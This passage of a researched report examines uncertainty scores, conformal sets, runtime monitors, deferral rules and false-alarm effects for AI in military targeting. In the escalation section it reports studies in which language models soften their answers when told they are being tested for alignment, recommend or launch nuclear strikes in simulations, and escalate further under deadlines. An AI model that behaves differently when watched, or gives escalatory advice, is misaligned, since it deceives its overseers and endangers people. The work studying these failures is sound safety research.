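With 99 examples and α = 0.1, q is the 90th smallest value. If q is 0.75, the set includes every label with a probability of at least 25%. A clear picture with 95% for "tank" gives the set {tank}. A picture of a vehicle half covered by snow, with 48% for "tank", 37% for "ambulance" and 15% for "truck", gives {tank, ambulance}. The second set is a good reason to alert the operator, who can see from it which possibility to rule out.

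The set is guaranteed to contain the correct label at least 90% of the time, however poor the model is. A poor model produces larger sets. But the guarantee only holds on average across cases. If 90% of pictures are ordinary and the other 10% are snowy, the sets could contain the correct label for 95% of the ordinary pictures and only 45% of the snowy ones, and the average would still be 90%.

It also requires the examples and the new cases to be exchangeable, which roughly means that any of the examples could equally have been a new case. *Adapting Prediction Sets to Distribution Shifts Without Labels* (2024) points out that real streams of data usually violate this. In a campaign fought entirely in snow, the operator in the example would get 45%. The set can never contain the right answer if the object is a howitzer, because the model has no label for it.

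Weighting can restore the guarantee under a covariate shift, where only the inputs change. According to *Conformal Prediction for Distribution-to-Distribution Regression* (2026), the method gives more influence to the labelled examples most typical of the new conditions. It works if the weights are correct, so someone has to know how the conditions have changed. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) tests the harder case of an unknown change, using synthetic data in which 10% of the inputs had shifted. Retraining improved coverage on hard cases but produced needlessly large prediction sets, especially with few labelled examples. The paper's own methods gave larger sets mainly to the hard cases. These tests used 200 to 5,000 labelled examples, but an army that has just met a new decoy may have none.

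### Withholding an answer or deferring to a person

In selective prediction, a system answers only when its score is good enough and withholds its answer otherwise. Engineers describe the result by two numbers: coverage, here the share of cases it answers, and the error rate on those cases. (In conformal prediction, "coverage" means how often the set contains the correct label.)

Suppose a model gives ten answers, ranked from most to least confident, and the sixth, ninth and tenth are wrong. The error rate is 30% if the system keeps all ten answers, 12.5% if it keeps the first eight, and zero if it keeps only the first five. If the top-ranked answer were wrong, an error would remain however few answers the system kept. Lowering the confidence threshold gives operators fewer cases to review but lets more errors through unreviewed.

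Selective prediction takes no account of who handles the withheld cases. Learning to defer does. In its simplest form, the system refers a case when

P(person correct | x) − c > P(model correct | x)

where c is the cost of the person's time on the same scale. Developers train this rule on cases for which they have the person's decisions as well as the correct answers. Suppose c is 0.05. On a snowy picture where the model has a 60% chance of being right and the analyst 55%, a selective system might withhold its answer, but a deferring one would keep it, because referral would make things worse. On a clear picture where the model has an 85% chance and the analyst 97%, it would refer the case.

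The deferral rule assumes that developers can predict the person's accuracy on each case. That requires many past decisions with known outcomes, which are hard to get when nobody later confirms what a target was. The rule also assumes that the person will perform as they did when developers collected the data. An analyst who took ten minutes per image then may have one minute in battle, and the rule itself can create this time pressure by sending too many cases at once. A rule fitted to one analyst may also not suit the next. The section on warnings covers how people respond to a withheld answer.

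### Three kinds of monitor on a runway

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier et al., 2026) groups monitors by what they observe. The first kind checks whether operating conditions fall within the operational design domain (ODD). The second compares the input with the training data. The third examines the model's internal values or output for signs of error, and includes calibration, ensembles and conformal sets. By this definition, the third kind also includes most of the scores that researchers call out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors, because they use values from inside the network.

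The researchers tested one monitor of each kind on a network that finds the runway in images of a landing approach. They trained the network on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 other runways. They counted an image as an error if the network missed the runway, marked something else, or drew a box that did not closely match the true one.

The conditions monitor checked the aircraft's position and angles against the limits of a normal approach. The input monitor checked each image's brightness, saturation, edges and entropy, much as the DLR team had done with its drone. The behaviour monitor stored the range of values in the network's last layer during correct detections and flagged results outside it. Excluding the model's mistakes from the stored examples is a refinement from Guérin and colleagues. In their tests, it raised the share of errors caught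 from 75% to 77%.

The network was wrong on 20% of the test images. These rates follow from the shares that Dario and colleagues report:

| Monitor | Errors flagged | Correct results flagged | Error rate on images kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Conditions | 23% | 20% | 19.6% |
| Input | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
| Model behaviour | 20% | 8% | 18.1% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 17.7% |

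The first two monitors did hardly better than chance, since an alarm that flagged a random fifth of the images would catch about a fifth of the errors. The behaviour monitor was clearly better, but it also missed four errors in five. Three unrelated random alarms with the same individual detection rates as these monitors would together catch about 51% of the errors. The three monitors together caught nearly half, which Dario and colleagues nonetheless take as a sign that they complement each other. The combination also flagged 41% of all images, and the images it kept were barely safer than those kept by the behaviour monitor alone.

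The results were very different on images damaged with noise, blur, fog or excessive brightness. Under the heaviest noise, the network was wrong on 82% of images. The input monitor flagged all of them, while the behaviour monitor caught only 6% of the errors, probably because the noise also distorted the internal values it relies on. In the thickest fog, the input monitor caught 96% of the errors, but 70% of its flags were on correct results. With a medium level of "frosted" blur, each monitor caught only about 16% of the errors.

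The condition and input checks seem most useful when something is badly wrong with the scene or the sensor. That fits the DLR flights, where simple limits worked well when the team deliberately flew far outside them. The behaviour monitor is better at finding errors on ordinary images. Dario and colleagues recommend applying the checks in that order, but conclude that their monitors still reject too many good results to be used in safety-critical systems.

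Engineers can also use a model's past errors to decide in which conditions to trust it. In *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025) trained a monitor on records of whether a driving system's detector had erred, along with the weather, scene, time of day and image quality. The monitor learns readable rules, for instance that the detector is reliable on a city street in clear daylight with a certain contrast. They report that on their driving data it improved safety more than existing monitors did, without reducing availability. Operators can also read the rule to see why the monitor raised a flag, which they couldn't learn from a score alone.

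### Confidence in language models

An analyst can ask a language model how sure it is, but the reply is more generated text. According to *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), the model has learned how people express confidence, so its stated confidence may not match how often it is right.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models and asked for a probability with each answer. They used the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated probability and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. Someone who guesses at random among four options and honestly states 25% scores 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as the one human volunteer, at 0.105. Five of the 15 models did worse than the honest guesser.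 The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 and nearly always stated either about 25% or more than 80%.

Small models can run on equipment in the field, but their stated confidence may be even less informative. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites tests in which models with 3 to 9 billion parameters stated near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right.

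Strong models can also badly misjudge their own ability on hard problems. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra choose open geometry problems that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving. On the 87 problems that remained after checks, its average forecast was 62%, but it solved only nine, or 10%. Forecasting 50% every time would have earned a better Brier score. The forecasts still ranked the problems better than chance, with an AUROC of 71%. The model solved 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or more and 5 of the other 70. This ranking could help someone choose which problems to attempt, but the model still failed on about three in four of the problems it rated highest.

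These were forecasts of success rather than confidence in finished answers, and there were only nine successes. The selection also favoured overestimates, because it left out problems that the model underrated. Still, intelligence analysts face a similar difficulty. They often ask questions whose answers nobody knows yet, so they have little opportunity to check a model's calibration.

### Repeated answers and second models

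A system can also ask a model the same question several times, with some randomness in the model's choice of words. It then groups the answers by meaning and calculates their semantic entropy, which measures how widely they spread over the groups. Suppose that software translates an intercepted message ten times. If six versions refer to a missile launch and four to a boat launch, the entropy is 0.97 bits, and an analyst should find a human translator. If all ten refer to a missile launch, the entropy is zero, even if the wording varies.

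Checking whether a model's repeated answers agree misses an error that the model makes every time. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, took questions that a model had answered wrongly and drew 15 more answers to each. They tested semantic entropy, which measures how much the answers differ in meaning. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, its AUROC for detecting errors was 88% when the wrong answers varied and 46%, slightly worse than guessing, when they were all the same. In the model families they tested, larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many repeated ones, so checking for agreement may catch a smaller share of larger models' errors.

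Reasoning before answering has a related effect, making errors less frequent but harder to detect by asking the same question repeatedly. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off, changing nothing else about the models. The chance that two wrong answers matched rose in all ten comparisons, including from 30% to 49% for the larger model on one set of mathematics problems. Reasoning also made the models wrong less often and reduced the share of problems on which more than half the answers were wrong by a factor of 2.7.

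Althoubi also tried weighting each answer by signs of confidence. Across 280 combinations of method, model and dataset, no weighting reliably beat a plain majority vote. When the smaller Qwen3 model assigned a higher probability to its answer, the answer was more likely to be right with reasoning off but more likely to be wrong with reasoning on. A threshold that catches errors in one mode could therefore flag correct answers in the other.

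A different model offers a more independent check. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B repeated the same wrong answer on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B kept repeating one. They also trained a small classifier to detect a model's errors from its internal values, then added a second model's internal values as input. This raised the AUROC from 73% to 83% for Llama 3.1 8B's repeated errors on science questions, even though the training questions came from another dataset. The method requires access to the second model's internal values, which commercial suppliers often don't provide.

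*Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2025) proposes a way to monitor AI agents, which carry out several steps by themselves. Each OOD alert would show the operator some of the agent's internal workings, so that the operator could judge whether the agent has failed or has adapted to something new. The paper does not test the idea in an experiment.

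### Checking answers against sources

Software can also split a model's answer into separate claims, find the documents relevant to each and test whether they support it. This can catch an invented date or a report that doesn't exist, even if the model repeats the invention every time. It works less well for claims that something has not happened, since the search may have missed the relevant document. In the study by Khaitan and colleagues, the model listed five problems as open although others had already published solutions.

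In the same study, one model translated each formal proof statement back into ordinary English, and another compared the translation with the original problem. This check revealed two omissions in early drafts. But it also passed two solutions that exploited conditions missing from the researchers' own version of the question, presumably because the text used for comparison lacked them as well.

A false record in an intelligence database causes the same problem with more serious consequences. Suppose an entry lists a clinic as a command post, and every later report repeats it. A language model given those reports labels the building a command post with 98% confidence. It produces the same answer ten times out of ten, a second model produces the same answer, and a check against the sources finds several supporting documents.

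A better uncertainty score would not solve this, because every score is computed from the inputs. Let x be everything the system receives and u(x) any measure of uncertainty. If the false record produces the same x as a true one would, u(x) is the same for both, and any threshold flags both or neither. The 98% confidence may even be well calibrated. If 2 in 100 such entries are false, 98% is the correct confidence for each, but the system cannot identify which two are false.

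Copied reports can make the evidence look stronger than it is. If three analysts independently identify the building and each has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that all three are wrong is 0.1%. If two of them copied the first, the chance is still 10%. Software that records where each report came from could count the copies as one source and flag an entry that nobody has verified for years. To find out what the building is now, someone has to get evidence that doesn't come from the entry, such as a recent picture of ambulances at the door. (The section on the 2026 Iran war covers an actual case of a false report, about a Chinese ship.)

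## How can a system recognise that a decision is high-stakes?

A confidence score estimates how likely an answer is to be wrong, but not how much harm the error would cause. A model that is 98% sure it sees a truck gives the same score in a traffic count and in a strike request, so the system needs a separate source of information about consequences. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) counts both severe harm that is hard to reverse and uncertainty or time pressure as marks of high-stakes systems.

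### When a review is worth its cost

A simple referral rule compares expected losses. Let p be the chance that the system's output is wrong, c the chance that a reviewer would catch the error, L the loss if someone acts on it, and k the cost of the review, including the delay. Without a review, the expected loss is pL. With one, it is p(1 − c)L + k, because some errors still get through and the review itself costs something. The review is therefore worthwhile when

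p × c × L > k

Suppose the threshold k is 5. A strike request has a 2% chance of error, a 60% chance that review would catch the error, and a loss of 1,000. The product is 12, which is above k, so the system should refer the request to a human operator. A routine vehicle count has a 30% chance of error, the same catch rate and a loss of 10. The product is 1.8, so the system should not refer it. A system that referred only low-confidence decisions would pass the strike request, at 98% confidence, and refer the vehicle count, at 70%.

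The catch rate can matter as much as the loss. If the reviewer of the strike request has thirty seconds and only the picture that the model used, c might be 0.1. The product then drops to 2, and the review is no longer worth doing. The decision is still as grave as before, so the low product is not a reason to go ahead. A quick look is the wrong kind of check, and somebody should get better evidence or hold fire.

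Reviewers also reject some correct outputs. If a reviewer wrongly cancels 1% of sound strikes and each cancellation causes a loss of 300, the expected loss is 0.98 × 0.01 × 300, or about 3, and the benefit of review falls from 12 to 9. Delay can do far more harm. When a missile is seconds from a ship, k may exceed any loss a review could prevent, and the crew has to rely on limits it set in advance.

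### Who sets the losses

L can't be measured with an instrument, so somebody has to decide how to weigh the death of a civilian against the death of a soldier whom the system failed to warn. Michael Santoro, a professor of management, discusses this problem in an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute, using a case in which intelligence has linked a threat to a white van and a white van appears. Soldiers will kill civilians if they fire too readily and miss attackers if they hold fire too readily. Santoro argues that doctrine and rules of engagement should set the balance between these errors, with legal and political accountability, and that individual operators can't set it consistently under pressure.

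He also calls a last-minute human override the least trustworthy way to fix an algorithm's errors in combat, because the operator has no more information than the system. In the referral rule, this means that c is small. That is plausible for an operator who sees only the system's screen, but much less so for one who can radio a patrol near the van. His case for setting the losses beforehand holds either way, because someone with thirty seconds to decide about a van should not also have to settle how much risk to civilians is acceptable.

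Thresholds set in advance are still disputed. Until 2018, US military doctrine included a non-combatant casualty cut-off value, the number of expected civilian deaths above which a commander needed higher approval. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch, quoted in Defense Daily, considers such a value critical because it forces a conversation about how much civilian harm is acceptable. The Pentagon says that its method of estimating harm is rigorous and that it updates the method routinely.

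A single cut-off can also miss grave cases. Suppose a planner sees a 90% chance that one civilian is in a building and a 10% chance that a wedding has brought 31. The expected number of deaths is 4, so a cut-off of 5 expected deaths would not send the strike to a higher level. A second limit on the worst plausible outcome would catch this case.

### Triggers in existing targeting rules

Armed forces had rules for identifying high-stakes decisions long before they had machine learning. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009) sets out American policy on two of them. The first is a list of protected places, such as hospitals and schools. Software can flag a proposed target if it is on the list or if a listed place lies within range of the weapon's effects. The list needs constant upkeep, and a later edition (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2015)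 has separate parts on nominating places, verifying and approving the list, distributing it, and handling places whose status changes.

The second is the collateral damage estimate. Planners examine what different weapons might do around the target and recommend ways to reduce the harm. An estimate that is too high stops strikes needlessly, and one that is too low leaves grave cases unflagged. A source in Defense Daily therefore suggests recalibrating the process if it shows a systematic error. Recalibration would not help with unknown facts. *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* mentions civilians whose presence nobody had identified, explosives hidden in a building and a block that collapses because of an unknown tunnel. It also attributes some deaths to decision-makers who misunderstood how certain the intelligence was, an error that affects p as well as L.

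A high estimate does not have to prevent action. The French joint doctrine centre, CICDE (2014), presents estimation as a decision-support tool "rather than a restrictive framework". Under that approach, the commander uses the estimate to help make the decision, whereas an estimate above the old American cut-off moved the decision to someone more senior.

The type of target can also determine who must approve a strike. The Joint Staff's *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)* (2009), a set of briefing slides, refers to a separate instruction for sensitive targets. The type of aircraft usually doesn't affect who must approve. According to a Defense Department letter that Manes (2010) submitted to a US court, drone-fired weapons generally get the same treatment as weapons from other aircraft.

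Some checks only test whether the paperwork is complete. According to Popular Science's *The Pentagon won’t say why its targeting manual was released online*, before intelligence agencies vet a target, its electronic folder must contain collateral-damage considerations and a statement of the intelligence that a strike would gain or lose. A Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction on developing targets also includes a sample checklist and a part on vetting and validation. Software can easily block a folder with an empty field, but it can't as easily detect that the information in a field is five years old.

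The last opportunity to recognise a high-stakes decision comes just before weapon release. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) cites the duty in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions to do everything feasible to verify that a target is not civilian. The same article requires attackers to cancel or suspend a strike if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one. CSIS notes that Maven Smart System brings information about civilian populations into the interface where users order strikes. Software could therefore, in principle, repeat the checks at that moment with the latest data.

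### Critical states

Other triggers learn from data which situations are grave. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. It estimates a value Q(s, a) for each action a in a state s, meaning the total reward it can expect after taking that action. Researchers call a state critical if the choice of action makes a large difference. One way to measure this is

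C(s) = max_a Q(s, a) − mean_a Q(s, a)

Suppose a drone can turn left, fly straight on or turn right. Over open ground, the three actions have values of 10, 9 and 8, so C is 1. Near a helicopter, they have values of 10, −40 and −60, so the mean is −30 and C is 40. With a threshold of 20, the system would flag only the second state. It would also ignore a state in which every action is equally bad, which makes sense because no intervention could improve the outcome.

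A low-confidence flag would probably fail near the helicopter. A system that chooses actions by their value is most confident when one action has a much higher value than the rest, so it may be very confident in the states where a mistake would be worst.

The average can hide a single disastrous option. If 99 actions are worth 10 and one is worth −1,000, C is only about 10, although the gap between the best and worst actions is 1,010. More fundamentally, the values depend on the reward the designers chose. If a simulated weapon earns points for hits and loses none for killing civilians, a crowded street will not register as critical. Target-recognition models usually have no action values, because they learn to assign labels.

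### Activation probes

With language models, the text often shows what is at stake. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to detect conversations in which a model's output could have serious real-world consequences, such as requests for medical advice. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text. The study used activations from layer 31 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

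Their main probe gives each word or piece of a word two scores: v_i for how strongly it suggests high stakes, and q_i for how much it should count. In essence, the probe calculates a weighted average:

f = Σ_i w_i v_i, with w_i = exp(q_i) / Σ_j exp(q_j)

The probe then converts f, the weighted average of the v scores, into a number between 0 and 1. In one test message, the word "jammer" scored as high-stakes, but the probe gave more weight to "research" and "purposes" and classified the message as low-stakes. With invented numbers, "jammer" might have a v of 6 and a weight of 0.1, and the other two words might each have a v of −2 and a weight of 0.45. The weighted average is then −1.2, which converts to 0.23.

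GPT-4o produced the training data by first generating situations and then writing messages to fit them in varied styles and languages. The researchers removed messages with middling stakes and messages whose stakes could be guessed from single words. They tested the probe on 6,461 texts from six other datasets, which included medical notes, mental-health posts and attempts to provoke harmful answers. None of the datasets was military. There seems to be no public test of critical states on data from a military system either.

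The best probes had an average AUROC above 91%, about as good as a medium-sized language model trained or asked to make the same judgement. They needed roughly a millionth of the computing, because the monitored model produces the activations anyway. But at a false-alarm rate of 1%, the best probe detected only 43% of the high-stakes texts, compared with 55% for the best language model. McKenzie and colleagues therefore suggest using a probe as a first filter and sending uncertain cases to a larger model or a person. Adding 32 labelled examples from the intended setting improved the probe significantly, and an army could supply that many from its own messages.

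Real use would probably be harder than the test, which excluded ambiguous cases. GPT-4o had supplied the test labels, although human checks largely agreed with them. The probe classified a question about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit as high-stakes because of the word "emergency", and jokes could lower the score of a dangerous request. Military writing might cause both kinds of error, because a routine note about storing missiles is full of alarming words and a strike request may consist mostly of coordinates and abbreviations.

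### Escalation

A rule applied to one target at a time can miss escalation. A strike can hit its intended target, harm no civilians and still provoke a wider war, for example by destroying a radar that an opponent relies on to detect a nuclear attack. A 1 in 1,000 chance that a wrong decision starts a war with a loss of 1,000,000 adds 1,000 to L, which doubles the loss in the earlier strike example. Requiring special approval for sensitive targets may cover the radar, but is less likely to cover a series of ordinary strikes that together have the same effect.

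Recent experiments suggest that a language model's judgement changes too easily for developers to rely on it to warn when a course of action it proposes is escalatory. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models how willing they were to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100, and varied the chance of success, domestic support, military and civilian deaths, and economic cost. Adding one sentence that said the model was being tested for alignment with human values lowered the average from 20.7 to 7.3. The chance of success had the largest influence on 17 of the models without that sentence, but when it was added, civilian deaths had the largest influence on 12, mainly because success and domestic support counted for less. The scenarios contained little detail and Chupilkin tried only one wording, but an army that tells a model it is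 being tested for restraint could overestimate how restrained the model will be in use.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 76 crisis scenarios, with options ranging from no escalation to nuclear use. Depending on the model, between 8% and 23% of the answers were nuclear options, nearly all of them threats. Each model answered every prompt five times, but all five answers agreed on only 43% of prompts. For 24% of prompts, the five answers were a mixture of nuclear and non-nuclear options.

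Repeating the same prompt could therefore expose some escalatory advice. In DeepSeek's case, 78% of the nuclear answers came from prompts that gave mixed results. But Gemini, the most consistent model, also chose nuclear use most often, at 1.9%, so agreement between runs is not evidence of restraint. The rate of nuclear answers was 31% when the model advised North Korea and 10% when it advised the United States. Part of that gap may reflect real differences in doctrine. The study has no answers from human officers for comparison, so it can't show whether the models were unusually escalatory.

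The language a model reasons in can affect whether it launches a nuclear strike. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), nine models advised a country whose opponent had no nuclear weapons. When that country was already certain to win, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40% of English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. In a separate test with an English prompt, it launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and in 37% when told to reason in Japanese. Five of the other models launched in most runs whatever the language. Touchent presented the decision as an academic game because several models refused to answer direct questions about a nuclear strike. A system that relied on refusals to recognise high-stakes decisions would therefore have missed this one when it was presented as a game.

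In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95% of the games. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained and lost every game against the other models. With a deadline, it escalated much further and won 75%. The roles and the incentive to win probably raised these rates, but GPT-5.2's change under a deadline suggests that a safety test without time pressure can miss dangerous behaviour.

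Payne's simulation also replaced some choices with more escalatory ones to imitate accidents. In one game, GPT-5.2 proposed nuclear strikes "strictly limited" to military targets, and a simulated accident turned them into all-out nuclear war. A trigger based only on the proposal's stated limits would have rated the stakes too low.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which five models sometimes escalated suddenly, and a 2025 study of 12 models in which stronger reasoning did not reduce the risk. It seems safer to trigger human intervention with a rule outside the model, though none of these experiments tested one. Such a rule could flag any step from conventional to nuclear force, any strike in a new country, or an unusual number of strikes within a day.

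### A school recorded as a barracks

All these triggers depend on information about the target, which often comes from the same records that put it on the target list. Suppose a database still lists a school as a barracks. The school is missing from the protected-site list, the harm estimate is based on soldiers instead of children, and the request goes to the usual level of approval. A probe would classify the request as an ordinary strike on a barracks. If the system assigns a loss of 10 to a mistaken strike on such a building, the referral rule gives 0.02 × 0.6 × 10, or 0.12, far below the referral threshold of 5. With the true loss of 1,000, the result would have been 12, and the system would have referred the decision to a human.

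Outdated records played a part in the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, according to reporting that Woodcock and Dorsey cite. They also recount testimony from a former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst that internal rules required staff to revalidate developed targets every three to five years, but that some records had gone years without review. A trigger based on the date of a target's last review could flag such cases even when the target's label is wrong.

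The date of a record should affect more than the estimated chance of error. The system also has to consider what else the building might be. With a 30% chance of error, a 60% chance that the reviewer catches it, and a loss of 10, the product is only 0.3 × 0.6 × 10, or 1.8. But if there is a 1% chance that a building with an old record is actually a school, and a mistaken strike on a school has a loss of 1,000, the product is 0.01 × 0.6 × 1,000, or 6, which is enough for a referral. The 60% figure is realistic only if the reviewer has evidence from outside the old record.

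## How many false alarms does it take to catch a rare error?

Most of the cases a detector flags for human review will usually be fine, because correct outputs far outnumber wrong ones. Suppose software nominates 1,000 targets and 20 are wrong. (The numbers are invented, here and wherever the example returns.) A detector with a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5% flags 16 of the 20 wrong targets and 49 of the 980 correct ones. Only about 25% of its 65 flags are right, and it misses four errors. At 15 minutes per flag, an analyst needs about 16 hours to review them all.

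Statisticians call the share of flags that are right the positive predictive value:

PPV = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of outputs that are wrong, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. If 200 of the 1,000 targets were wrong, 80% of the same detector's flags would be right. If only two were wrong, about 3% would be. Developers often test detectors on sets in which half the cases are bad, and there the figure would be 94%. An operator who has seen only the test results may therefore be surprised by how often the flags are false in use.

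A detector can still be worth having when three out of four of its flags are false alarms. An analyst would find 16 wrong targets among the 65 flagged, compared with one or two among 65 picked at random from the 1,000. Reviewing all 1,000 would take 250 hours.

### Why a more sensitive detector can stop fewer errors

Suppose engineers change the detector's threshold to make it more sensitive, which raises the detection rate to 95% and the false-alarm rate to 20%. The detector now flags 19 of the wrong targets and 196 of the correct ones. Only 9% of these 215 flags are right, and reviewing them takes about 54 hours. The detector now raises an average of about ten false alarms for every error it flags, up from three at the stricter setting. But catching the three extra errors adds 147 false alarms, or 49 for each.

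Designers in safety-related fields usually accept this trade-off. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes a "fail-safe approach" of setting alarm thresholds very low so that the system misses as few critical events as possible. This works if people handle each flag equally well however many there are. But suppose reviewers recognise 70% of the flagged errors at the strict setting and 50% at the sensitive one. They would then stop about 11 errors at the strict setting and 9.5 at the sensitive one, even though the system flags more errors there. The sensitive setting stops more errors only if reviewers recognise more than 59% of the errors it flags.

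Recognition could fall because reviewers have less time for each flag. If the unit still has only 16 analyst-hours, each of the 215 flags gets four and a half minutes instead of 15. Recognition could also fall because reviewers who keep finding false alarms come to expect them. Psychologists call this the "cry wolf" effect, and the evidence for it is mixed.

### Experiments on false alarms

In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) gave 32 students two tasks at once. The students used a joystick to keep a drifting ball in place and pressed a key whenever a deliberately hard-to-read gauge left its permitted range. These failures occurred in half of the 80 trials. Some students had no alarm, some had a perfect one, and the rest had one that was right in 60% of trials. For one group, this imperfect alarm caught all 40 failures but also sounded in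 32 of the 40 normal trials. For another, it never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures.

The researchers measured accuracy by d′, which is zero for someone who can't tell failures from normal readings and rises as they get better at it:

| Alarm | Accuracy (d′) | Average time to respond to a failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.03 | 0.82 seconds |
| Perfect | 3.20 | 0.42 seconds |
| Many misses | 2.61 | 0.88 seconds |
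| Many false alarms | 2.04 | 1.91 seconds |

Students with many false alarms did worse than students with no alarm. They still agreed with 93% of the true alerts but took much longer to do so, probably because they checked the gauge first. They also wrongly accepted 35% of the false ones. Their joystick control suffered even while the alarm was silent, when they had no need to watch the gauge because this alarm never missed a failure. Dixon and his co-authors suggest that conspicuous false alarms may make people distrust a system as a whole.

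With about eight students in each group, the sizes of these effects are uncertain. Wickens and Colcombe found nearly the opposite in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (2007). In each of two experiments, 12 student pilots did a similar joystick task while looking for aircraft on a collision course. The alert was right about 75% of the time in both experiments, but for every 80 aircraft it made 10 misses and 10 false alarms in one, and 4 misses and 16 false alarms in the other. The pilots who had more false alarms were far more accurate (d′ of 3.38 compared with 1.89) and controlled the joystick better.

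They also responded about a second later in some conditions, which may have helped by giving the flight paths time to become clearer. But Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain the size of the improvement. They also warn against extending the result to alerts that are usually false, because about 70% of the alerts in their second experiment were true. Even in the worst group in the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, 56% of the alarms were true. Both figures are well above the 25% and 9% in the targeting example.

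A Canadian study with a defence research agency comes closer to military work, though its alarms were even more reliable. In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias* (Knocton, Hunter and colleagues, 2021), 70 people looked for mines in sonar images with the help of software that drew a box around anything it classified as a mine. The researchers set the software's false-alarm rate at 12% or 24% and adjusted its misses so that it was right on 83% of the images either way. Participants who didn't know the rate reported mines more readily when it was higher, the opposite of the cry-wolf effect. They got no feedback during these trials, so they never learned which alarms were false and had little reason to lose trust in them. Participants who knew the rate trusted the software more and were almost equally ready to report a mine at either setting.

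The software did not make participants more accurate. They were right on 81% or 82% of images with it, and on 84% without it after some practice. An aid about as good as its user may not help much. Wickens and Colcombe report from earlier research that people may do better by ignoring an aid once its reliability drops below roughly 75%, but that they often continue to depend on it.

That threshold is a poor guide when errors are rare. In the targeting example, the strict setting handles 94.7% of the 1,000 targets correctly and the sensitive setting 80.3%, so both pass. A detector that never raised a flag would catch no errors and still score 98%.

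### False alarms at work

Air traffic controllers work with frequent false alarms, and the best field study found no cry-wolf effect among them. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined radar tracks around 497 real-world warnings that two aircraft were getting too close, 47% of which were false. Facilities with more false alerts did not have more late or missing responses to true ones, or more cases of aircraft losing their required separation. Controllers had often acted before the alert sounded because they were already watching the traffic, whereas an analyst may first see a target when the software flags it.

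Other alerts are wrong or unnecessary more often. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that controllers handling traffic between airports did not need 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* reports that most of the alerts it examined received no response. This could be a cry-wolf effect, but controllers also have no reason to respond to an alert about a problem they have already solved.

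Results from driving studies are also inconsistent. In *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (2026), participants ignored warnings once the researchers introduced false alarms, whether or not the system was fairly reliable. The paper also cites simulator studies in which drivers complied with warnings about equally often at different false-alarm rates. In one, false alarms helped, because drivers who had learned to ignore the system were less affected when it missed a critical event.

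Frequent false alarms seem likely to slow people down and make them check more. It is much less certain that they cause trained people with their own view of the situation to stop responding to true alarms.

### Missing what is rare

People miss rare things even without misleading alarms. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for an object. When the share of images containing it fell from 50% to 1%, the share of those images in which people missed it rose from 7% to 30%.

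*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When the object was rare, people could still distinguish it from everything else about as well, but they required more evidence before reporting it. The effect was not reliably smaller for professionals, such as radiologists and airport screeners, than for novices. The average effect was large but may be exaggerated, because smaller studies tended to report bigger effects and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data.

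*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) instead attributes most misses of rare objects to drifting thoughts. In the experiment, 60 people searched for objects that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. If this explanation is right, telling reviewers to accept weaker evidence will not help much, but shorter shifts might.

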